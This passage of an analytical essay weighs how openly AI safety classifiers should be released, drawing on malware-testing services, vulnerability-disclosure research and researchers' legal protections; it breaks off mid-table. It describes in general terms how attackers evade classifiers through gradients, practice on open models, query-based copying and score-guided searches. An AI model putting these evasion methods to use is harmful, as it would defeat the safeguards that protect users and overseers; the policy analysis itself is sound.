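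The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes two customers of the service. One tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers, which cost a single retailer about $292 million. Another built Scan4you into Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected over 11 million computers. These cases show that serious criminals tested their malware before attacking, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without that testing.

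On 27 May 2025, police in several countries seized three related sites and AVCheck, one of the largest services for testing whether antivirus software detects a piece of malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites were for. Some of the services also disguised malware. Prices ranged from $15 to $1,000, depending on how many tests the customer wanted, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. The FBI linked one of the seized sites to developers of the Ryuk ransomware and to at least 37 other investigations.

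Closing a service seems to deter some users. When Scan4You went offline in May 2017, the security company Trend Micro expected Scan4You's customers to move to the only major rival still running. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* reports no significant growth at that rival and concludes that most of the customers stopped using public services. They may have switched to private tools, which Trend Micro could not see. The size of AVCheck eight years later also suggests that demand survived.

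Trend Micro's experience with Scan4You is also evidence for a less drastic restriction, which is to monitor access. Scan4You's operators had stopped file scans from reporting back to Trend Micro, but they still checked web addresses against the company's servers. Malware authors usually ran these checks just before a campaign, so Trend Micro could often block the addresses before anyone used them. When a defender can observe an attacker's tests, those tests may help the defender more than the attacker. The risk of such testing is therefore a much weaker argument against a monitored endpoint than against giving everyone a private copy of a classifier.

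### What the weights add

An attacker with a classifier's gradients can use them to choose changes to an input instead of guessing, and so can an auditor. Withholding the weights prevents the attacker from using the gradients directly.

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, uses "white-box" only for attacks made with full knowledge of a system, including its training data. By that definition, someone who downloads a guard model without its training data has only grey-box access. NIST says inside knowledge can be crucial for stronger attacks, but it considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the ordinary interface.

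Leibowicz and colleagues argue that any determined attacker with a trained deepfake detector can hide the traces it detects. Developers of one common kind of image generator already train it to produce fakes that a second network misclassifies as real. They could also train it against a published detector, even if they only want more realistic pictures.

This evidence, from research and expert judgement, is a good reason to expect that gradients help attackers, but it doesn't show how often attackers would bother to use them when queries are enough.

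### Practice on someone else's model

An attacker who cannot download a closed classifier may practise on an open one and hope that the two make the same mistakes. Even a small overlap in their mistakes can defeat a ban. Suppose practice gives him 20 texts that each have a 2% chance of passing the closed classifier, instead of 0.1%. The chance that at least one passes rises from 2% to 33%.

Evidence is mixed on how much different detectors' mistakes overlap. Leibowicz and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two organisations train the same published design on different data. The two detectors have slightly different weaknesses, but practising on one still makes it much easier to get past the other.

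Tests of real systems suggest that different classifiers can have few weaknesses in common. One Granite Guardian model caught most of the violations of financial rules that Microsoft's service missed entirely. Publicly known jailbreaks failed on Fable 5, and Trajectory Labs needed days to adapt an older approach to Anthropic's new safeguards. Both of these tests involved whole chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers. The risk is probably greatest when a company publishes a classifier closely related to the one it uses.

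### A harm score as a target

Anyone who can score how harmful something is can also use that score to try to find more harmful versions. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes an experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug developer. The company's software proposed new molecules and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. For a talk at an arms control conference, the company changed the software to reward predicted toxicity instead. Within hours it produced 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent and others that it predicted to be even more toxic.

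Nobody made or tested the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug discovery methods, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a search, not that the molecules were poisonous.

An attacker could use a safety classifier's score for the same purpose without having the weights. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria through ordinary queries, in effect using it as a reward model. A provider can make this harder by returning only verdicts, limiting the number of queries and looking for suspicious patterns. The paper on the toxicity experiment recommends a public API for such models, with code and data available on request, rather than complete secrecy.

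The comparison with drug discovery, however, exaggerates the danger from most safety classifiers. A poisoner could use a toxicity model to find out which molecules are likely to kill. A classifier that detects talk of nerve agents has learned to recognise such talk, not to predict whether a recipe works, so someone who maximised its score might get text that merely sounded more dangerous. The score would be more useful for producing harassment, where the words themselves do the harm, but people can write abuse without a classifier.

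### Secrets inside a classifier

A classifier may reveal something about its training data. According to NIST, attackers can sometimes work out whether a model's training data included a particular item, or reconstruct parts of the data, and some of these attacks need only queries. This is especially worrying for a CSAM classifier trained on verified abuse images, because a leak could further harm the children shown in them. But NIST is describing machine learning in general, so its account doesn't establish how large the risk is for any particular classifier.

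The rules behind a classifier can be sensitive too. The US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Someone who obtained the list would know which signs to avoid.

Developers can limit such leaks by choosing what goes into the classifier. Anthropic says the agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the developers protected privacy by testing the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of users' conversations, and it was 96% accurate. However, artificial prompts may be a poor guide to how the classifier handles real conversations.

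### Who should get a deepfake detector?

Leibowicz and colleagues use the term "detection dilemma" for the problem that detectors become easier to evade as more people get access to them. Journalists and human rights groups need detectors to check videos, but people who make fakes can use the same detectors to test whether their fakes will pass.

The paper describes five levels of exposure for a detector, from most to least exposed: published weights, unlimited public queries, a published design without the trained weights, a service for approved users, and private use by one organisation. It uses invented characters to show whom each level stops. Bully Bob is a teenager who makes fake videos of his schoolmates with consumer apps. Nation-state Nancy works for a secret military intelligence organisation and has a staff of experts. If only approved users can reach the detector, Bob cannot test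 his videos on it. Nancy steals a journalist's password, but the provider notices the extra traffic and locks the account.

Keeping a detector secret does not make it more accurate. In a competition that Facebook funded, the top entry on Facebook's own test videos was about 83% accurate on them but only 57% accurate on videos from real users, where it ranked 905th. The best entry on the users' videos was about 65% accurate, although nobody had made those videos to evade detection. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that if developers share too little, fewer people will work on better detectors and most defenders will not get the latest ones.

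They therefore recommend an intermediate level of access, which they call "goldilocks exposure". A few trusted organisations would get the strongest detectors. Civil society groups would vet other users and give them weaker versions, with monitoring and rate limits. Groups that vetted carelessly could lose their access. The researchers recognise that this could leave journalists in poorer countries with little access unless someone pays for vetting and training there. They leave open who should get access, what kind of access they should get, and how to choose them.

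The proposal is based on reasoning and consultation with ten people from the media, technology companies, research and human rights work, not on a trial. It suits moderation endpoints better than built-in classifiers, because a provider can limit who queries an endpoint, but every chatbot user can see when the chatbot blocks a request. Leibowicz and colleagues class immediate action on content as the strongest signal a defender can give an attacker.

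### What restriction achieves when attackers can query

NIST and Leibowicz et al. both recognise that attackers can defeat a classifier, or build an approximate copy of it, through queries alone. Restricting a classifier to an API therefore cannot make it safe from attack, but it denies attackers direct access to the gradients and lets the provider monitor their attempts and fix a flaw everywhere at once.

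The *International AI Safety Report* describes a growing consensus that people should judge the openness of AI models by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing alternatives already allow. By that standard, publishing the weights of a closed classifier could add a lot of risk, because it would let attackers both rehearse attacks in private and compute gradients. Giving a known researcher scores and a higher rate limit on a monitored service would add much less. An attacker could still steal the researcher's password or results, but attackers can already test the classifier through the product.

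Restricting access can also be worthwhile even if it does not stop experts. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. When it tested safeguards against biological misuse on two systems released six months apart, experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. The tests covered whole systems, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from classifiers, though the institute lists real-time monitoring among the causes.

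The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes judging safeguards by how much they slow misuse. The method, set out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), starts by recording how many harmful requests each tester gets answered as they spend more time on the task. The developer then adjusts the results for measures such as account bans and estimates how many real attackers the delay would deter.

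Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a chatbot. Of these, 900 would give up within an hour, 90 would spend up to five hours and 10 would persist for weeks. A classifier that takes seven hours to defeat stops all but the last 10. If access to the weights cut this to two hours, 100 people would get through instead of 10. Restricting access would therefore prevent nine-tenths of that misuse, even though it would not stop the 10 most determined attackers.

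If restricting access to a classifier stops most attackers, that is a large benefit against harassment or fraud, where each offender does limited damage. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because one remaining attacker might be enough to cause a catastrophe. How much the restriction helps there depends on whether people with the skill and patience to defeat the classifier also need the chatbot's help.

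Experts can also pass on what they learn. Citadel's developer built testing into a kit for other criminals, and the institute's 10-minute success relied on a vulnerability that was already public. The delay protects people only until someone shares a working method. After that, their protection depends on how quickly the provider learns of the flaw and fixes it.

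## What software security learned from disclosing flaws

Providers often learn of a flaw because an outsider finds it. People in software security have argued for decades about whether that outsider should tell only the company or everyone. Outsiders now usually warn the company first and publish later. This practice works because of several facts about software, only some of which are true of safety classifiers.

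### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In the 19th century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People often cite his principle against "security through obscurity", the practice of trying to keep a system secure by hiding its design.

Under the principle, designers should not depend on the design staying secret, though they need not publish it. The principle does assume that the key stays secret. Keys are commonly 128 random bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying them all would take more than 10 trillion years, and a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. If someone steals the key, the owner can generate a new one instantly and keep the design.

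No part of a classifier works like a cryptographic key. The weights are expensive to replace, every customer usually shares the same ones, and each answer to a query reveals a little about them. A retrained model may also repeat many of the old one's mistakes. The threshold is easy to change, but anyone who sees scores alongside flags can soon estimate it. A hidden test set comes closest to a key, because its custodian can replace it if it leaks. But keeping the test set secret only helps keep measurements of the classifier valid and doesn't protect the platform that uses it.

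A provider that withholds the weights therefore relies partly on obscurity. This may still be worthwhile, since it slows attackers down, but Kerckhoffs's principle is a reason to ask how much protection would remain if the weights leaked. Account bans, human review and the chatbot's own refusals would still work, but a platform that relied only on the classifier would be vulnerable.

### From secrecy to deadlines

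Researchers who found a software flaw used to tell the company and wait for a fix, with no deadline. Some companies took so long that in the 1990s frustrated researchers turned to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They published the details of flaws whether or not a fix existed, sometimes with code for an attack, a practice known as full disclosure. Supporters said this pushed companies to act, while critics said it left users defenceless.

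Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline, whichever comes first. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates such reports, has long used a 45-day deadline, and Google's Project Zero adopted a 90-day one.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that sets a disclosure deadline to limit the harm to society, and a software company that responds by deciding how quickly to produce a patch. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, report the model's conclusion that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is best, and that a shorter deadline can make companies deliver patches sooner. They also cite an earlier analysis of real cases, which found that early disclosure led companies to release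 patches earlier, and a study which found that companies lost market value when flaws in their products became public. That loss gives companies a reason to write safer software, but also to prefer that flaws stay secret.

### Swire's model

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) starts from two slogans that cannot both be right everywhere. Computer scientists say "there is no security through obscurity," while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships." Swire distinguishes four cases by how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

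| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: weigh the benefit against the risk |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Military: keep it secret |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. An army that walks into a hidden minefield cannot start again, but a hacker can easily probe a firewall thousands of times and learn from each attempt. Swire therefore expects secrecy to protect firewalls, mass-market software and encryption less well than military bases. He makes an exception for keys, passwords and safe combinations.

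The model has a variable for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) discusses it in connection with surveillance, where Swire thinks secrecy helps a great deal. An attacker can learn a lot from each query to a moderation endpoint that returns numeric scores. Anthropic's original limits on AI development requests were invisible to users, so attackers learned much less from them, but honest users were also left uninformed.

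Swire also argues that disclosure helps more when many independent users need to protect themselves, there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and no central authority can impose a fix. These conditions apply to a downloadable guard model, which many developers may be running without the knowledge of the company that made it. A built-in classifier has a single operator that can fix it, so a private report gives that operator the information it needs, but no reason to act quickly.

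Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, replied to Swire's draft that computer security differs fundamentally from physical security, because people notice a stolen chair but may not notice that they have been hacked. Without outside reports, a classifier's provider may likewise not know that anything is wrong, because a harmful text that gets through looks to the provider like any harmless one.

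### Attacks before and after publication

Arora and colleagues measured attacks with 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate users, so any attempt to break in could be counted as an attack. They counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws over nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the flaws.

The researchers estimate that publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Both estimates are weakly supported. The 0.74 is the average of eight comparisons between successive periods. The first three average about 2.0, each with a standard error of about 2, while the other five average roughly zero. In a second analysis, which ignores how long a flaw has been public, they estimate the effect of publication at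 0.11. They also find more attacks on patched flaws than on published flaws without a patch.

The timing of the attacks suggests an explanation. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, but 16 days after when a patch came out at the same time. Arora and colleagues conclude that patches give attackers useful information, presumably because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. An attacker could compare two versions of a downloadable guard model in the same way, but would have much less to compare with a hosted classifier that can only be queried.

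*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) studied attacks that exploit software flaws before the flaws are disclosed. Both researchers worked at Symantec, the antivirus company, and they searched records from 11 million customers' computers between 2008 and 2011. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

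The size of that increase is uncertain, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections after it. They also studied only flaws that attackers already had, so the study does not show what disclosure does to a flaw no attacker has found. Both sides of the debate can still cite it, because secrecy left a few targeted victims exposed for ten months and disclosure brought far more attacks on people who had not installed a patch.

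Full disclosure may affect the timing of attacks more than their number. In a comparison of full and limited disclosure, summarised on a Temple University course site, full disclosure led to earlier attacks, spread across more targets, but left the total volume unchanged. Attackers used each flaw more intensively and for a shorter time.

### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

Publishing a flaw gives attackers little if they would soon have found it anyway. Two 2017 studies estimated how often a second person independently finds the same flaw.

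In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data from a private group on more than 200 exploits that used zero-days, flaws for which no public fix existed. They measured how many of these flaws other people discovered and made public. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked at more than 2,600 flaws reported to software developers and counted how many were reported by at least two separate parties.

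| Study | Flaws | Found by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, 2002–2016 | 0.87% in 90 days; 5.76% in a year; 40% in 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome browser, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox browser | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |

The two studies measured different things. The private group was looking for flaws it could exploit, and often used different methods from researchers who report flaws to developers. Two people who both report flaws in Chrome are more likely to look in the same places. Herr and colleagues also corrected their first version, which had counted some automatic duplicates and repeat reports from one person as rediscoveries. The correction lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox but did not change their overall conclusion.

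Neither study could detect flaws that a second finder kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about Ablon and Bogart's data, which show how often flaws become public rather than how often a hostile government finds them. It adds that the dataset is small and may be unusual.

The studies imply different levels of risk for a private reporting period. By Ablon and Bogart's figures, fewer than one flaw in 100 would become public through someone else during a 90-day deadline. But Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so more than 6% of Chrome flaws and more than 13% of Android flaws had a second finder in that time.

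Rediscovery rates also give a clue to how many flaws remain. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) says that the security writers Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier reach similar conclusions in different words. Geer thinks flaws are scarce enough for someone to buy them all, and Schneier calls them plentiful but unevenly spread. The paper itself argues that modern software always contains more undiscovered flaws. If flaws are plentiful, fixing one does little to stop an attacker who can find another.

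Two teams of testers could estimate the number for a classifier. If they search independently and find *n₁* and *n₂* flaws, of which *m* are the same, the total is roughly

*N* ≈ *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*

If two teams each find 200 flaws in a guard model and only two of the flaws are the same, the estimated total is about 20,000. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. The teams would also have to agree on when two texts the guard missed count as the same flaw, which is harder than pointing to the same line of code.

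### More reports than repairs

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. By mid-November 2026, public records listed more than 100,000 new flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled.

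Repairs lag behind reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries. Developers had fixed 217, or about 4%, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 that were still unfixed. A deadline can hurry a company that has been ignoring a report, but it is less useful to a small team with hundreds of reports to deal with.

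In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws that researchers had found with help from AI models. Word of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. By five days after the patches, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation.

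The rediscovery rates from 2017 are probably too low now that anyone can search the same code with the same AI model. That is a reason to shorten deadlines, but the backlog of repairs is a reason to lengthen them. Anyone who sets a deadline for classifier flaws will face the same conflict if testers and attackers both automate their searches.

### Security products that customers could not review

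Antivirus programs and firewalls, like safety classifiers, filter what gets through. Some makers of these products used licences to control who could publish tests of them.

Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, told customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. It invoked the ban after the magazine *Network World* published a comparison of firewalls that included one of the company's products. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court ordered the company to stop using the clause. The court objected that presenting the ban under the heading of "rules and regulations" could make customers believe the law forbade reviews. It did not decide whether a company may enforce a ban that is plainly a term of its contract.

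In 2018 NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body. NSS Labs alleged that they had conspired to shut out testers who did not follow the organisation's standard, and that companies used their licences to prevent independent tests. It settled with CrowdStrike in 2019 and dropped its remaining claims later that year, so the case ended without a final ruling on whether such restrictions are lawful.

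Neither case gives testers of classifiers a right they can rely on, but the cases show that companies have restricted tests of security products for reasons that had little to do with attackers. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, which extends Swire's model, treats winning customers as a separate motive for secrecy. A ban on publishing error rates can protect sales without improving security.

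### Where the comparison breaks down

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against borrowing the conclusions of software security. They wrote after a dispute about GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. Developers of similar models argued that attackers could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the threat and that obscurity would not work. Two master's students published their own copy of GPT-2 to show how easily it could be replicated.

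Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these arguments often hold for software. Developers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users easily. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. For AI research, they tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits human habits. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can remove people's tendency to trust a familiar voice.

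That reason is weaker for safety classifiers, because developers can change them, though the change seldom removes a flaw completely. A tester can check a software patch by repeating the attack, but a classifier's flaws are statistical. Suppose a guard model misses 40% of threats written in a certain style, and the developer retrains it on the examples that a tester reported. If the model now catches those examples, that proves little about other threats in the same style. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of them, the tester needs about 300 new examples with no misses. Coordinated disclosure for classifiers therefore needs either an agreed miss rate at which a flaw counts as fixed, or a disclosure deadline that applies whether or not the flaw is fixed.

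A fix can also harm other users. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, and its classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The provider responds to a report by lowering the threshold, which raises recall to 95% and the false positive rate to 2%. The classifier now catches 50 more harmful prompts but flags 9,990 more harmless ones, about 200 for each additional harmful prompt caught. Retraining may achieve a better balance, but it takes longer. Software patches can cause problems too, and Bilge and Dumitras cite a study suggesting that more than 10% of security patches contain new bugs. But developers can correct those bugs without reopening the original flaw.

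Shevlane and Dafoe also give a reason specific to detectors for not making them freely available. Grover, a model built to write fake news articles, came with a detector for them. When its developers kept only the articles that had got past the detector, those articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. The exception also shows why providers need outsiders' reports, since a provider cannot train on failures it has never seen.

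How quickly a fix reaches users depends on where the classifier runs. A provider can update a hosted classifier for everyone at once, as it would a website, so the disclosure deadline could be shorter than for downloaded software. The provider should still announce the update, or it will damage research, as Jigsaw did by silently retraining Perspective.

Nobody can withdraw the copies of a guard model that developers have already downloaded. A flaw in one is therefore closer to the flaw in master-key locks that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Replacing a guard model is much cheaper, but each developer has to hear about the flaw, download the new version and choose a threshold again. The new version may also be worse at something else, as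 Llama Guard 4 was on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. Publishing the flaw alerts attackers, but it may be the only way to reach all of these developers.

Shevlane and Dafoe limit their analysis to deliberate misuse and say that it should be only one input to a decision about publication. This limit matters for classifiers because many of their faults are false alarms. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that Perspective scored German text too high or that an endpoint flags harmless sentences about Muslims. The risk of misuse is therefore little reason to keep such findings secret, although the testers may have needed the same access an attacker would want.

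Findings about the content a classifier misses need more care, and researchers can choose how much to publish. An overall miss rate helps an attacker very little, a description of the kind of content that gets through helps more, and working examples or a tool that produces them help most. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most useful to attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. Less skilled attackers need the examples or the tool, because only skilled ones can work from a description.

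Publishing the weights goes further than any of these. An attacker can use a reported flaw only until the provider fixes it, but he can keep searching published weights for new flaws until the provider replaces the classifier with one that makes different mistakes. Open-source software survives similar exposure partly because people who read the code can often send the developer a corrected line. Someone who studies a classifier's weights may find its failures faster than a black-box tester and learn more about their cause but, like the tester, can send the developer mostly examples of what the classifier gets wrong.

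## Legal protection and controlled access for outside researchers

Outside researchers who report a classifier's mistakes may have broken the provider's terms of service to find them. The provider can close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract, and in the United States it can also try to use anti-hacking and copyright laws against them. A promise not to punish good-faith testing would remove much of this risk, but researchers would still need separate arrangements to get more queries, raw scores or a fixed version of the classifier.

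### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual ChatGPT users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for businesses and developers uses the same words. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to "intentionally bypass or interfere with" guardrails unless Anthropic has authorised it beforehand. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid developers to "attempt to bypass" the company's protective measures.

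Under these clauses, a researcher needs permission to measure how much harmful content a built-in classifier misses, but not how often it blocks harmless prompts. To estimate the false positive rate, she sends harmless prompts and counts the blocks. This bypasses nothing, and Anthropic says a block does not by itself indicate a violation. To estimate recall, she has to ask the chatbot for harmful content, which Anthropic's policy treats as a way of bypassing guardrails.

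The position is less clear for a moderation endpoint, which returns a score and blocks nothing, so a text that scores too low has arguably not bypassed anything. This ambiguity may help explain why some researchers have tested OpenAI's endpoint while others have avoided it.

OpenAI's consumer terms also forbid users from extracting output automatically, so a researcher who wants to test ChatGPT as the public sees it has to enter prompts by hand. A 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts requires 30,000 attempts, which would take 500 hours at one prompt a minute.

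The three companies also restrict what researchers may build from their models' answers. OpenAI forbids customers to use output to develop competing models, though its business agreement exempts classifiers that the customer does not distribute. A researcher could therefore train a guard model on GPT's answers for her own study, but if it competed with OpenAI's products, she could not publish the weights for others to check. Anthropic requires authorisation to train any AI model on Claude's outputs. Google forbids developers to use its service to build competing models or to replicate any part of the service.

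OpenAI's business agreement also bans model extraction. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues trained stand-in models to reproduce an endpoint's scores, to reduce the number of queries they needed. An auditor who does the same could find it hard to show that this isn't extraction.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) says only that Google "may" make exceptions on educational or scientific grounds, so a researcher who relies on one cannot be sure it covers her work until Google has decided.

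A tester's financial risk under OpenAI's business agreement is probably small. The agreement caps most liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which is nothing for someone who used only the free moderation endpoint. However, the cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that a deliberate bypass qualifies. The tester is more likely to lose her account. OpenAI can suspend a customer who breaks the agreement, without notice if necessary, and a researcher may need the same account for all her other work.

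### Documented suspensions and reported fears

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. It withholds the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, but describes one in which an artist found that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. This is good evidence that a company can shut out an inconvenient tester, but the test concerned copyright, not a safety classifier.

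The evidence of fear is broader but weaker. It comes from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, who describe researchers delaying work, choosing milder topics or sharing results only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample excludes people too worried to start, and say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

Published studies have the same gap, since they come from people who went ahead. But in one documented case, Young left OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers out of a test of guard models because of the companies' terms, even though no one had been suspended.

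Company statistics do not show how often researchers lose accounts. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that total covers all users. If one banned account in 10,000 belonged to a researcher, there would be 145 such cases, and nobody outside the company could identify them.

Longpre and colleagues cite no lawsuit by an AI developer against a researcher who tested its model. Their closest example is a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, to which OpenAI responded by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

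### Computer-misuse and copyright law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second ground, holding that someone exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a system that are off limits, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A customer who sends a forbidden prompt through her own account has therefore probably broken a contract rather than this law. Her legal position would be weaker if the company banned her and she opened another account.

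The Act also carries criminal penalties. In 2022 the Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defines as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover every test of a classifier. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

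If a researcher finds that a safety classifier flags too many harmless sentences about Muslims, the finding concerns bias and is hard to call a security flaw. *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, warns that existing legal protections may not cover such work. Researchers may therefore have the least legal protection when their findings are least useful to attackers.

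Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A company could argue that its safeguards are such a measure. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, AI researchers asked for one covering "trustworthiness" research, including research on bias, but the Office refused, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports.

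Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports why Shira Perlmutter, who headed the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against an exemption for AI research. She accepted that the trustworthiness of AI systems matters, but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to address it. She also said the harms the researchers described came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201, the DMCA's anti-hacking provision. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on exemptions, had supported one for AI research.

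Perlmutter's reasoning is less discouraging than the refusal to grant an exemption. An exemption would not have kept a researcher's account open if Section 1201 is not what lets a company close it. The reasoning also suggests that much AI testing may not violate Section 1201, though only a court can decide that.

A new round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office set a deadline of 24 August 2026 for petitions. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. Researchers who missed the deadline would ordinarily have to wait for the next round.

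Companies have tried to use Section 1201 against automated data collection. Google sued SerpAPI, which scrapes its search results, and a judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but left Google free to refile, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page. The case did not involve AI testing, but auditors of classifiers also depend on automated tools. Stoltz (2026), in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, argues that researchers and journalists need such tools to analyse what people post online.

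### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue good-faith researchers. It would treat their work as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no claim under Section 1201 and waive any terms that forbid the research. Under the technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, let them appeal through a transparent process and restore wrongly suspended accounts.

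In return for legal protection, researchers would test only the systems covered, protect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Someone other than the company would need a say in what counts as good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic each kept that decision for themselves, so a researcher could not know in advance whether the companies' promises would protect her.

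A company cannot protect researchers from criminal prosecution, so a safe harbour would not let them create illegal images to test a classifier. Longpre and colleagues wrote for the American legal system, and they acknowledge that the objections to their plan deserve more study.

A promise not to ban researchers' accounts carries a greater risk of misuse than a promise not to sue them, because an attacker posing as a researcher could make many more attempts before the provider bans the account. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers register in advance, giving their affiliation, topic, timetable and API key. When the provider's software flags an account, staff would check whether the activity fits the registered plan. An independent reviewer could hear appeals, perhaps within 30 days.

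The paper also compared the policies of seven developers. The table shows the four whose classifiers or terms have featured most in this field, and includes later developments.

| Developer | Position in the 2024 review | Terms and programmes since |
|---|---|---|
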